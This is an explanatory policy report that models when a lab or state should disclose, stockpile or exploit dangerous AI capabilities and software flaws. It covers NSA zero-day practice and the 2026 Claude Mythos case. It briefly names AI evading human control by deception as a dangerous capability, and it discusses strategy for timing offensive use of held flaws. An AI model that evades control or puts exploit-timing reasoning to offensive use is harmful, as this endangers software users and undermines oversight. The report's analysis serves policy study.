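# Disclose or exploit first: what a lab or state should do after finding a dangerous AI capability

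## What a discoverer must decide

People who find a flaw in widely used software can report it so that the maker fixes it, keep it secret, or use it to break into other people's computers. The laboratories that build the most advanced AI models, and the governments that watch them, now face the same choice. They may find a single flaw, or find that a model can uncover thousands, and they may know this months before anyone else. They then have to decide whom to tell, and when.

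The *discoverer* is the laboratory, state or researcher that first finds a vulnerability or a dangerous capability. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. It is called a *zero-day* while the software's maker does not know about it and so has not fixed it. A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that would cause serious harm if misused. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) takes its list of such capabilities from a US executive order of 2023, since revoked. The list covers helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities across many targets, and evading human control by deception. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper thought such definitions too vague. A company that cannot tell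 what counts may report everything for fear of liability, or stay silent because it doubts that the law would protect it.

Deciding whether to disclose is difficult because the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing a finding reduces harm and when it adds to it. They considered whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and have the skill to use it, and whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread.

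### The options

The discoverer can issue a *public warning*, which tells everyone at once but need not include the dangerous capability itself. When OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it said it was withholding the trained weights of the larger versions, the numbers needed to run them, because it feared misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a researcher can release some parts of the work and withhold others, choosing from basic results, detailed results, code, data, a trained network, and an easy-to-use tool. Each of these is most useful to people who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to have found it themselves.

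It can also tell those who are able to fix the problem first, and the public after a set period. This is *coordinated disclosure*, the usual practice for software flaws, where the maker commonly gets 90 days. The *fix window* is the time between a warning and the point at which most of those at risk are protected, and coordinated disclosure aims to let as much of it as possible pass before attackers learn of the problem. O'Brien and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI capabilities. A finder would report to a coordinator inside the US government, which would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them.

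A discoverer may prefer to tell only a government, but the government must then decide whether to disclose the capability or keep it secret. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, China has a pipeline that sends newly found software vulnerabilities to the state, which either reports them to the developers or keeps them for offensive operations. The United States has a formal *equities process*, which weighs the offensive value of a secret flaw against the harm of leaving it unfixed.

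A discoverer may also say nothing while it strengthens its own defences. This is hard because most states run the same commercial software as their rivals, and a private company usually has to issue the repair. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, 2010) considered whether a government could arrange for patches behind the scenes and concluded that adversaries would grow suspicious. They recall that in the Second World War the Allies let some German attacks succeed, because stopping them would have revealed how much the Allies knew from codebreaking and radar.

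The other kind of silence is exploitation, or using the discovery before anyone else knows. In *Disclose or Exploit?*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2020) treat this as two decisions, whether to exploit a vulnerability and for how long. In their model, a state must first spend resources turning the flaw into a working weapon. It then gains from each day of use until either it or the other side discloses the flaw. The state that discloses first also benefits because its own companies and users become safer and its reputation improves. A state can therefore do both, for example by exploiting a flaw for a year and then disclosing it.

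*Holding* covers both kinds of silence and the case of a discoverer that has not yet decided, all of which look the same from outside.

### Some vocabulary from game theory

Most models in this field come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player's *best response* is the choice with the best result for that player, given what the other players do. An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices in which every player is playing a best response, so no player gains by changing its own choice alone. It is a prediction of what self-interested players will end up doing, and it can be an outcome that none of them likes.

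In a small example from Moore and colleagues, two states may each find the same software flaw, and a state that finds it must either stockpile it or report it. If one state alone holds the flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, the advantages cancel. If either reports it, both score 0. An unfixed flaw also exposes both populations to ordinary criminals, which lowers each state's score by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Both states reporting is an equilibrium only when δ is exactly 1. Otherwise, a state that expects its rival to report does better by stockpiling, because there is always some chance that the rival never finds the flaw.

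A state in this game that finds a flaw also cannot tell whether it was first or whether its rival has secretly known about the flaw for a year, a distinction that matters in real life.

*Private information* is anything that one player knows and another does not. A *signal* is an action from which others can infer some of it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that knows privately whether its tests have found a hazard and how advanced its research is. If the laboratory publishes a warning, it proves only that the hazard exists. But hazards turn up more often in advanced projects, so a competitor who reads the warning also learns something about how far the laboratory has got, which the laboratory may not have meant to reveal.

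### A break-even rule

The simple calculation below shows what the choice between holding and disclosing depends on. The rule it uses is this report's own illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a discoverer that keeps its discovery secret gains a benefit g each year, in intelligence, commercial advantage or whatever else it values, until somebody else finds the same thing. The *rediscovery rate*, λ, is the yearly chance of that. When that happens, the discoverer suffers a one-time loss L. Disclosing today causes a loss E, the harm that attackers do during the fix window, and no loss afterwards. The discoverer discounts the future at a rate r, so a loss next year weighs slightly less than the same loss now.

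In any short stretch of time the holder collects g and runs a risk λ of losing L, for a net flow of g − λL. That flow fades for two reasons: the discounting, and the growing chance that the game is already over. A flow that fades at the combined rate r + λ is worth its size divided by that rate, just as a perpetual annuity is worth its yearly payment divided by the interest rate. So holding is worth

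(g − λL) / (r + λ)

and disclosing is worth −E. As long as L is larger than E, disclosure wins when

λ > (g + rE) / (L − E).

Suppose one year's use of the secret is worth 1, rediscovery causes a loss of 20, the fix window causes a loss of 2, and the discount rate is 5%. The threshold rediscovery rate is then 1.1 divided by 18, or about 6.1% a year. At that rate, about sixteen years would pass on average before anyone else rediscovered it, but holding is no longer the better choice because one rediscovery wipes out twenty years of gains. Measured rates for ordinary software flaws fall on both sides of 6.1%, so the rule alone cannot settle the choice for software either.

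| Case | g | L | E | Disclosure wins when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 20 | 2 | 6.1% a year |
| Discoverer bears half the losses | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11.7% a year |
| Discoverer gains nothing from the secret | 0 | 20 | 2 | 0.6% a year |
| Slow, costly fix | 1 | 20 | 10 | 15% a year |
| No fix | 1 | 20 | 20 | never |

The second row matters most for policy. A laboratory or spy agency rarely bears all the damage when a secret gets out, because much of it falls on hospitals, foreign users and small companies. If the discoverer bears only half of each loss, so that L is 10 and E is 1 from its point of view, its threshold rises to about 11.7%. At any rediscovery rate between 6.1% and 11.7%, it will hold the capability, though everyone taken together would be better off if it disclosed. The same gap appears in Moore and colleagues' game, where a state that sets δ to zero ignores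 the harm criminals do to its own public.

The gap may be even wider, because much of what a state gains by exploiting a flaw is someone else's loss. If the gain and the loss cancel, g drops out of the sum for the world as a whole and the threshold falls to 0.6%. Whether they cancel depends on who is spying on whom, and why.

Holding can also serve defence, which the simple rule does not show. Suppose a discoverer gains nothing from the secret itself, but six months of quiet work with the people who write the fixes would cut E from 2 to 1. With L still at 20, waiting is better than immediate disclosure as long as the rediscovery rate stays below about 11% a year. Above that, the risk that someone else finds the capability during the six months outweighs the better preparation. Coordinated disclosure rests on the same reasoning, and the length of the delay matters because a longer delay gives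 others more time to find the capability.

In the bottom row, where no fix exists and disclosure does as much damage as rediscovery would, the rule never favors disclosure. Disclosing causes the whole loss immediately and with certainty, while holding delays it to an uncertain date and brings some benefit in the meantime. A case for disclosure then has to rest on something the rule leaves out, most likely that a warning might persuade competitors or governments not to build the capability, or to agree on limits. That political claim is harder to support than a claim about patches.

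### Why a capability is not just a bigger flaw

Many AI researchers have taken their ideas about disclosure from computer security. OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and its critics replied in the same terms. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these ideas were a poor fit for AI. They point out that software patches are often easy to make, take weeks and remove the problem completely, and that automatic updates then deliver them to users.

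A dangerous AI capability can't be patched the way a software flaw can. In one example, criminals committed fraud by using synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be changed overnight. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor the calls and put up with false alarms, and the makers of a voice generator can train it to get past the detector. Some weaknesses fall in between. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. In the terms of the rule, E rises towards L.

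A laboratory can restrict who uses the model, but this works only during its *capability lead*, the time in which only the discoverer and those it chooses have the capability. In April 2026 IAPS put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. If a lead lasts seven months on average, the rediscovery rate is about 170% a year. (A rate above 100% means that the expected wait is shorter than a year.) With that rate in the starting case, disclosure is better unless the fix window does almost as much harm as rediscovery, about 18.9 out of 20, or the secret is worth around thirty times as much each year. The lack of a patch is a reason to hold a capability back, but the short lead is a reason not to, and much of the disagreement over AI disclosure is about which reason is stronger in a given case.

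The news that a capability exists is also useful to competitors. A competitor who hears that a model can do something new learns that it is possible and worth paying for, whereas one who hears that a large program has a flaw still has to find it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) repeats an old remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built. It also warns that a company that reads a rival's test results may conclude that it is falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up. A competitor's decision to speed up in this way is *pursuit*.

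*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives the best historical evidence. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw its military use. Only one other person, Lev Landau, is known to have had the idea in the next six years. After news of nuclear fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each worked out within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard tried to persuade the others to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April. By the end of April, the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

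In the language of the rule, somebody else's announcement raised λ from a few per cent a year to near certainty in days. But the episode supports a narrower claim than the remark about the bomb, because the physicists learned a scientific result in January 1939 that made the missing step almost obvious. A bare warning that a model has become dangerous gives a competitor much less to work with. How much less is an open question, and it probably varies by capability.

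The third difference is the number of flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw has one to handle, but a laboratory whose model can find flaws can keep finding more. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The discoverer therefore has to decide what to say about the model and, separately, what to do with each flaw. Anthropic announced the capability publicly and sent the unpatched flaws through coordinated disclosure, which Ding uses as his opening example.

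Finding many flaws at once also changes the terms of the rule. When thousands of reports arrive together, programmers can't get to them all quickly, so the fix window for each flaw lengthens and E rises. Once a competitor has a similar model, it can find many of the same flaws, so rediscovery also comes in batches. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI weakens all three conditions that coordinated disclosure needs. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the patch must arrive before they find it independently, and users must have time to update before attackers can work backwards from the patch to an attack.

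### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats λ as fixed, whatever the discoverer does. Later sections drop that assumption. A competitor may speed up in response to a warning, in which case disclosure has a downside that E does not include. A competitor may also speed up in response to suspicious silence.

Someone may also steal the discovery, or an employee may leak it, and whoever gets it would have it without needing to develop it. The yearly chance of a leak adds directly to λ, so a discoverer facing a 3% yearly chance of rediscovery and a 4% yearly chance of theft is over the 6.1% threshold, although neither risk alone would put it there.

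A crisis between states is the hardest thing to add to the rule. The rule counts losing the secret as a loss of L and ends the game there, but between armed rivals the danger may start at that point. *Crisis bargaining* is the theory of why states that would both prefer a settlement sometimes fight instead. One standard explanation is private information, since a state that hides a strength cannot easily get its rival to take that strength into account when they bargain. Another is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will be stronger later and cannot bind itself to keep the terms. A capability lead can produce both problems, because the leader has a reason to hide what it has, and a rival that guesses the truth has a reason to act before the lead grows.

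## The case for keeping the discovery secret and using it

American agencies have exploited secret software flaws since at least the 1990s, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*. Until 2010 they had no joint procedure for deciding which flaws to keep secret. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, made the decision. By the early 2000s the agency was comparing the intelligence it stood to gain from keeping a flaw secret with what it stood to lose. Most of the arguments for keeping a discovery secret come from people who worked in or near that system and were thinking about individual software flaws.

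### What agencies need the flaws for

The fullest public defence of keeping vulnerabilities secret and using them is *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016), by Dave Aitel, who had worked for the NSA, and Matt Tait, who had worked for GCHQ, its British counterpart. They argued that an agency once had to put its own people or informants at risk to listen to a foreign target, while hacking collects more and endangers nobody. An agency that can't hack will go back to the dangerous methods or collect communications in bulk, which invades the privacy of far more innocent people. For the police, a zero-day may be the only way to open a suspect's locked phone.

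Flaws also take time and skill to exploit. Aitel and Tait wrote that an agency needs about two years to put a new flaw to full use, and that the people who can turn one into a dependable tool are rare and hard to train. Some reformers had proposed that the government use each flaw briefly and then hand it to the software's maker, which Aitel and Tait called "a mindbogglingly terrible idea".

One of their reasons was that a patch shows rivals exactly what was wrong with the program. A rival that has recorded its own network traffic can then search the recordings for signs that somebody used the flaw, and may find spying software that the agency left behind. Aitel made the related point, in a 2016 debate that The CyberWire reported, that flaws cluster, so disclosing a less useful one draws attention to the part of the program that contains a more useful one.

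Their most disputed claim is that disclosing and patching a flaw doesn't disarm anyone else. They reported that most experts saw no clear evidence of overlap between the zero-days used by Russia and China and those used by the United States. If the stocks are separate, each disclosure removes a flaw the United States could exploit without removing any that Russia or China use. But no agency can inspect its rivals' stocks, so a lack of evidence for overlap is weak evidence that the stocks are separate.

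Aitel and Tait also argued that reporting flaws one at a time barely helps defenders, because popular software contains so many others. They conceded that reporting hundreds together might do more good. A laboratory with a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds thousands, can report flaws on that scale, so this part of their case is much weaker for AI discoveries than for the NSA's flaws in 2016. The argument that a patch can expose past operations still applies.

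Few people on this side want to keep every discovery secret. Aitel and Tait would disclose a dangerous flaw in software that Americans use often and adversaries rarely use. FedScoop reported that Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until April 2017, said the agency discloses "something like 90 percent" of the flaws it finds. Calls to disclose the rest grew louder that year, after the WannaCry malware spread with the help of an NSA hacking tool. Ledgett (2017) answered in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* that disclosing every flaw would be dangerous and would not make networks secure. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, had written that the government should not "completely forgo" its stock of flaws, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

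Outsiders can't check the 90 percent figure, and it gives every flaw equal weight. An agency could reach 90 percent by disclosing nine minor flaws and keeping the one that gives access to most of the world's computers.

### "Nobody but us"

Some flaws may be safe to keep secret because nobody else could use them. American officials call this test "nobody but us", or NOBUS. In a 2013 newspaper interview, Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA from 1999 to 2005, gave the example of an encryption weakness that only an enormous bank of supercomputers could exploit. If no other country has the machines, then in his view the agency has no obligation to get the weakness fixed. Other countries could also be unable to use a flaw if exploiting it required a secret key or a tap on a particular cable.

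Under the break-even rule, a true NOBUS ("nobody but us") flaw has a rediscovery rate of zero, so holding it is the better choice even if the secret is worth very little. But it is hard to know that a flaw is NOBUS and will remain so. Theft can also end the monopoly. In the week that Aitel and Tait published their article, somebody released a collection of hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA. Aitel and Tait took the release as a reason to hold more flaws, so that an agency that loses one set of tools has another ready. It is at least as good a reason to doubt that a flaw will stay NOBUS for long.

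A very strong AI model looks like an ideal NOBUS ("nobody but us") case, since only its operator can use a flaw that no other model can find. But that advantage lasts only as long as the model's capability lead. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. By late August, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had introduced "a growing family of models with similar capabilities", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

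### Why both sides stockpile

Aitel and Tait thought America's rivals would never accept similar limits. The stockpiling game of Moore and colleagues offers a reason. In this game between two states, A finds the flaw first with probability p, and B does so with probability 1 − p. If A finds it first, B fails to find it later with the same probability p, so p measures A's skill compared with B's. The payoffs are the ones given earlier, and each state loses δ to criminals while nobody reports the flaw.

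Suppose the states are evenly matched, so that p is 0.5, and δ is 0.2. A alone finds the flaw a quarter of the time, B alone a quarter of the time, and both find it half the time. The formulas in the paper then give A these average scores:

| | B stockpiles | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stockpiles | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| A reports | −0.3 | 0 |

A scores higher by stockpiling whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stockpile and each scores −0.2, though each would have scored 0 if both had reported. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table supports stockpiling for a single state, because a state that reports alone gets the worst score of all. For the two states together, it supports an agreement to report, if each could check that the other was complying. Moore and colleagues say they do not endorse the aggressive outcome.

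The result depends on how skilled the states are and how much harm they count. If B stockpiles, A's choice makes no difference when B alone finds the flaw. By stockpiling, A gains 1 − δ when it alone finds the flaw, and loses δ when both do. Writing a for a state's skill (p for A, 1 − p for B), stockpiling is the better choice when

a²(1 − δ) > 2a(1 − a)δ, which simplifies to δ < a / (2 − a).

Evenly matched states both stockpile as long as δ is below one third. If one state is twice as skilled as the other, the weaker one starts reporting what it finds once δ passes one fifth, while the stronger one keeps stockpiling. If the stronger state is nine times as skilled, the weaker one starts reporting once δ passes about one nineteenth. Moore and colleagues conclude that disclosure is least likely between equals, and that clear superiority on one side might bring a kind of stability. They also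 note that a weak state that would always report its discoveries seldom has many to report.

In Moore and colleagues' model, a state that gives no weight to the harm done by criminals (δ = 0) always stockpiles vulnerabilities. Moore and colleagues suspected that military commanders were underestimating this harm, and suggested public campaigns to make them take it into account. Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* criticizes Aitel and Tait on similar grounds, because they judged the government's procedure mainly by its effect on spying.

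In the second game, a state that keeps a flaw uses it to attack. Whichever state strikes first gets 1 and the other gets −1, and the model leaves out harm from criminals. Here q is the chance that A strikes first if both states have the flaw. When q is above one half, A attacks however unskilled it is. If the states are equally skilled, A reports only if q is below one quarter. It is never an equilibrium for both states to report. If B always reports what it finds, any flaw still open is one B hasn't found, so A can safely plan an attack. At worst, B finds the flaw later and has it fixed.

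Moore and colleagues then let the rediscovery chance, r, vary separately from skill. For evenly matched states, their payoffs imply that both stockpile when the harm, δ, is below (1 − r)/(1 + r). When r is 0.1, roughly the figure Moore and colleagues took from Windows flaws, that threshold is about 0.82. When r is 0.9, it is only about 0.05. In the NOBUS case, r is zero and both states always stockpile. If rival laboratories' models tend to find the same flaws, r is high, and the game implies more reporting.

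That prediction did poorly in at least one case. Moore and colleagues thought that flaws in industrial control systems were so easy to find that r was close to 1, and they cited the lack of reported attacks as a sign that states were holding back. In the same year, 2010, researchers uncovered Stuxnet, a worm that had damaged the control system of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The games also assume only two states, attacks that always succeed, and no retaliation.

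### When to use a held flaw

A state that has decided to keep a flaw still has to choose when to use it. Using it may reveal it, but if the state waits, someone else may find and fix it before an important occasion comes. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice. It defines *stealth*, S, as the probability that a flaw will still work next year if its holder uses it now, and *persistence*, P, as the probability that it will still work next year if the holder doesn't. In the model, the holder knows the current year's stakes but only the odds of what later stakes will be. The holder uses the flaw whenever the stakes reach a threshold, T.

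Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let V be the value of having a working flaw, and let w be the discount factor, so that a gain next year counts for w times as much as the same gain now. If the stakes are s, using the flaw is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV. The two are equal at the threshold:

T = w(P − S)V

The holder always gets at least wSV, the future value of a flaw that it has used. On top of that it gets s in the years when it uses the flaw, and T, the extra value of an unused flaw, in the years when it waits. On average the larger of s and T is 1/2 + T²/2, so

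V = 1/2 + wSV + T²/2

Solving the two equations with w at 0.9 gives the following results.

| Stealth S | Persistence P | Value V | Threshold T | Chance of use in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 96% |

When P falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold drops from 0.34 to 0.06, so a holder that had been waiting for a fairly serious occasion would use the flaw for almost anything. The lower P pushes the holder to exploit first, but it reduces the flaw's value by only about a tenth, because early use recovers most of what waiting would have earned. The last row applies the model to an AI capability whose lead lasts seven months on average and has about an 18% chance of lasting a year. With a lead that short, immediate use is the better choice in the model at almost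 any stakes.

The threshold also depends on how rare high-stakes occasions are. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes. If the stakes are 1 to 6, a holder with the first row's numbers does best to use the flaw on a roll of three or more. If they are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it should wait for a five or a six. They argue that international politics looks more like the second die, so a potential attacker may be quiet only because it is waiting for a war. But if persistence falls to 0.4, the holder should use the flaw on a roll of two or more, even with the second die.

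They thought that Stuxnet fitted the model. It relied on four zero-days at once, so it probably had low persistence, and its designers made it stealthy enough to go undetected for 17 months. The attackers used it quickly, while the stakes were high, and delayed Iran's nuclear programme by perhaps six months. As an example of a mistake, they cited China's decision in 2010 to cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in a dispute over a detained fishing captain. China controlled 97% of the world's exports, and that control might have lasted for years if it had not used this weapon. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources, and China could not use the same threat again.

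Axelrod and Iliev also predicted that as people searched harder for flaws, each flaw would become less persistent and its holder would use it sooner. AI greatly increases that searching. Fast rediscovery is a reason to attack in their model because the holder has no option to disclose, whereas in the break-even rule it is a reason to disclose. Waiting is a poor choice in both models, and a holder who can either disclose or attack will choose according to how much it values fixing the flaw compared with using it. A government agency with a mission abroad and little responsibility for hospitals at home will lean towards use.

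### The laboratory that says nothing

A laboratory can exploit a dangerous capability without attacking anyone. It can use a model that finds flaws or writes software inside the company, and gain a little every month while competitors don't know the model exists. These gains are fairly steady, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that when stakes are constant, the best policy is to use a resource as soon and for as long as possible. Internal use also reveals little, so the capability is almost as likely to remain usable if the laboratory uses it (S) as if it doesn't (P). The stakes needed to justify using it are T = w(P − S)V, where w is the discount factor and V is the capability's value. T is then close to zero, so the laboratory has no reason to wait under Axelrod and Iliev's model.

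A laboratory could defend secrecy with better arguments than profit. An announcement would show competitors how advanced its research was, as Ding's model predicts, and might prompt them to pursue the same capability. Months of secrecy would also give the laboratory time to test the model and secure its computers before thieves knew there was anything to steal. These benefits are real but go mostly to the laboratory. If the capability is finding flaws in other companies' software, those companies stay exposed while the laboratory says nothing.

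Governments have a reason to prefer that a laboratory share its discovery only with them. A state with private access to a model gains a lead over other states without building the model itself, and that access is most valuable in the months before release.

### American agencies and Claude Mythos

The handling of Mythos in 2026 shows how strong this attraction is, because the NSA, which hacks foreign networks, reportedly had the model before the main civilian defence agency did. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials. Anthropic gave the model to around 40 organisations and named only 12. On 19 April Axios reported, in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, that the NSA was among the others, even though the Defense Department, which oversees it, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two days later it reported, in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's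 Mythos*, that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks, did not have the model.

Early reports described defensive work. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, which drew on a Bloomberg report, said the NSA was scanning its own systems for weaknesses and had tested the model on Microsoft software. Bloomberg's sources did not say what the model had found, so it is unclear what the NSA did with any new flaws, which would be useful for both defence and attack.

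The White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that some officials doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* suggested that the government had apparently sought to monopolise the model through the NSA's access. Doubts about computing capacity would explain the refusal just as well, and more users would also have made the model harder to contain.

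Reports of possible offensive use by the NSA appeared in June. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) said that Anthropic's engineers were helping the agency build its own applications, but that it was unclear whether the agency was using the model in live operations. The Financial Times, as recounted by Tom's Hardware, reported that about six engineers were working inside the agency and that the work could extend to breaking into Chinese and Iranian networks. Semafor wrote that the NSA was "apparently using it for offensive purposes". In August Defense One, citing the New York Times, described the use as experimental. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. These accounts show that the NSA was interested in offensive use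 and preparing for it, but not that it has broken into a foreign network with Mythos.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official told The Economist's defence editor that Mythos had been used in an authorised exercise to test the NSA's internal networks. Senator Mark Warner had said in June that the NSA's director told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, but the official said Warner had misunderstood. The same month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a newer model, because the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic. The administration later lifted the restrictions that had cut off access. A government that relies on a company's model can lose it through a decision made elsewhere in the same government.

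Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, made the clearest statement on the record on 27 August: "We want access to all the models." An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order's stated purpose is to test for advanced hacking abilities, and it rules out compulsory licensing. Even so, an agency that both defends and attacks could have the model up to a month before outside defenders did. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had yet handed over an unreleased model.

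### Preparing without revealing the flaw

The main practical objection to keeping a discovery secret is that the holder can't easily protect itself in the meantime, because rivals would notice the patch. Moore and colleagues build this into their games, where a state can use a flaw to defend or to attack but never both. Aitel and Tait's own argument raises the same problem. If Russian analysts can read a patch closely enough to uncover old American operations, they can also notice an unexplained patch.

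The objection is weakest for systems that nobody else runs. *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit* (The News International, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that by July CISA also had Mythos and was using it to scan the government's own code for flaws. Repairs to code that only the government runs reveal little to a rival. An agency can also disconnect its most sensitive machines, or watch its own networks for signs that somebody is using the flaw, without the software maker's help. But none of this protects banks, hospitals and power companies, which run the same commercial products as everyone else.

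Aitel and Tait suggested that the government could get Microsoft to fix the flaws that Chinese researchers were finding and pretend that its own testing had discovered them. That would stop rivals from using those flaws while America kept using its own, but it would work only if American spies knew what the rivals had found. A model that produces thousands of fixes might also provide cover, because analysts will find it harder to tell which one a spy agency cared about. AI also helps analysts find it, so the cover may not last.

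A state could instead use a flaw until it suspects that others have it, then disclose it immediately. The later model by Chen, Han and colleagues allows this. Aitel and Tait accept such a suspicion as a good reason to disclose, since disclosure gives the maker time to prepare a patch. The plan works only if the agency notices in time, and it may not learn that somebody else has the flaw until the attacks begin.

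Preparing quietly is even harder when the secret is a capability, because the maintainers of much of the world's software need to prepare, and each one given access is another person who knows about it. By June 2026 Anthropic had extended its programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

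## The case for warning everyone at once

Anthropic chose the roughly 150 organisations in Project Glasswing. A hospital or small company outside the programme ran much of the same software, with many of the same flaws, and had no say in the choice. People who favour immediate public warning object to anyone, whether a company or a spy agency, deciding who gets protection first. If the discoverer tells everyone, each person at risk can disconnect a machine, switch to another product or watch for break-ins without waiting for a patch. The software's maker can't put off the repair, because its customers know about the problem.

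Private warnings can also give whoever controls them the wrong incentives. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (2020) describes an earlier model of a broker who sells advance notice of flaws to subscribers. The broker always has a reason to leak the flaws, because attacks on non-subscribers persuade more people to subscribe.

### Pressure on software makers

Distrust of secrecy is older than computers. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) recounts that Auguste Kerckhoffs advised in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy stole the system. In the 1990s security researchers began publishing flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often because makers had ignored their private reports. Members of this full-disclosure movement argued that companies used to deny that flaws existed, and that customers, unaware of them,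 kept buying the products.

The main evidence that publicity gets flaws patched sooner comes from Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC, which receives reports of flaws and passes them to makers, with records from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated how likely a maker without a patch was to release one at any given moment. Publication multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. If the chance were otherwise constant, a patch that would have taken 100 days on average would take about 40.

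That finding is old and dates from when few companies paid for reports of flaws and many users installed patches by hand. It also measures when the patch appeared, not how many people were attacked. A flaw that every criminal knows about for 40 days may do more harm than one that no criminal knows about for 100, so even some reformers prefer partial disclosure. The Open Technology Institute's *Bugs in the System* notes that a maker can need months to fix a product, and its users can take even longer to update.

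Newer evidence shows that the original problem persists, but it does not update the estimate. Park and Park cite recent research in which companies still quite often denied flaws and left them unfixed. In 2025 Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, began testing a way to put pressure on makers with less risk to their customers. About a week after telling a maker about a flaw, the team announces that the flaw exists, according to a revised version of *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024). Customers then know that a repair is due, while attackers learn much less than they would from a full description.

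### Rescorla's challenge

Faster patches do not prove that publishing flaws makes anyone safer. In 2005 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether it did. Publishing a flaw causes a harm C_pub, because attackers use it against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. If the finder keeps quiet and criminals find the flaw, they first exploit it in private, which adds a harm C_priv, and then it becomes public anyway. Let p be the chance that criminals find it. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

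p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

This is close to the break-even rule, with g = 0, E = C_pub and L = C_priv + C_pub. Rescorla thought C_priv was small because only a few criminals would share the secret and it would probably leak within about a month, while users took months to patch. If C_priv is a tenth of C_pub, publishing is better only when p is above 91%.

To estimate p, Rescorla checked whether researchers were using up the supply of flaws. If the supply is nearly endless, two people will seldom find the same one. He grouped 1,391 flaws from a US government database by the year the faulty software came out. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. He found no clear decline in any of the four operating systems he examined separately. His estimate most favourable to disclosure, which he thought was biased in that direction, was that researchers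 would find half of the flaws in about two and a half years. Even then, with a 3% discount rate, publication was the better choice only if discovery by criminals was at least 12% worse.

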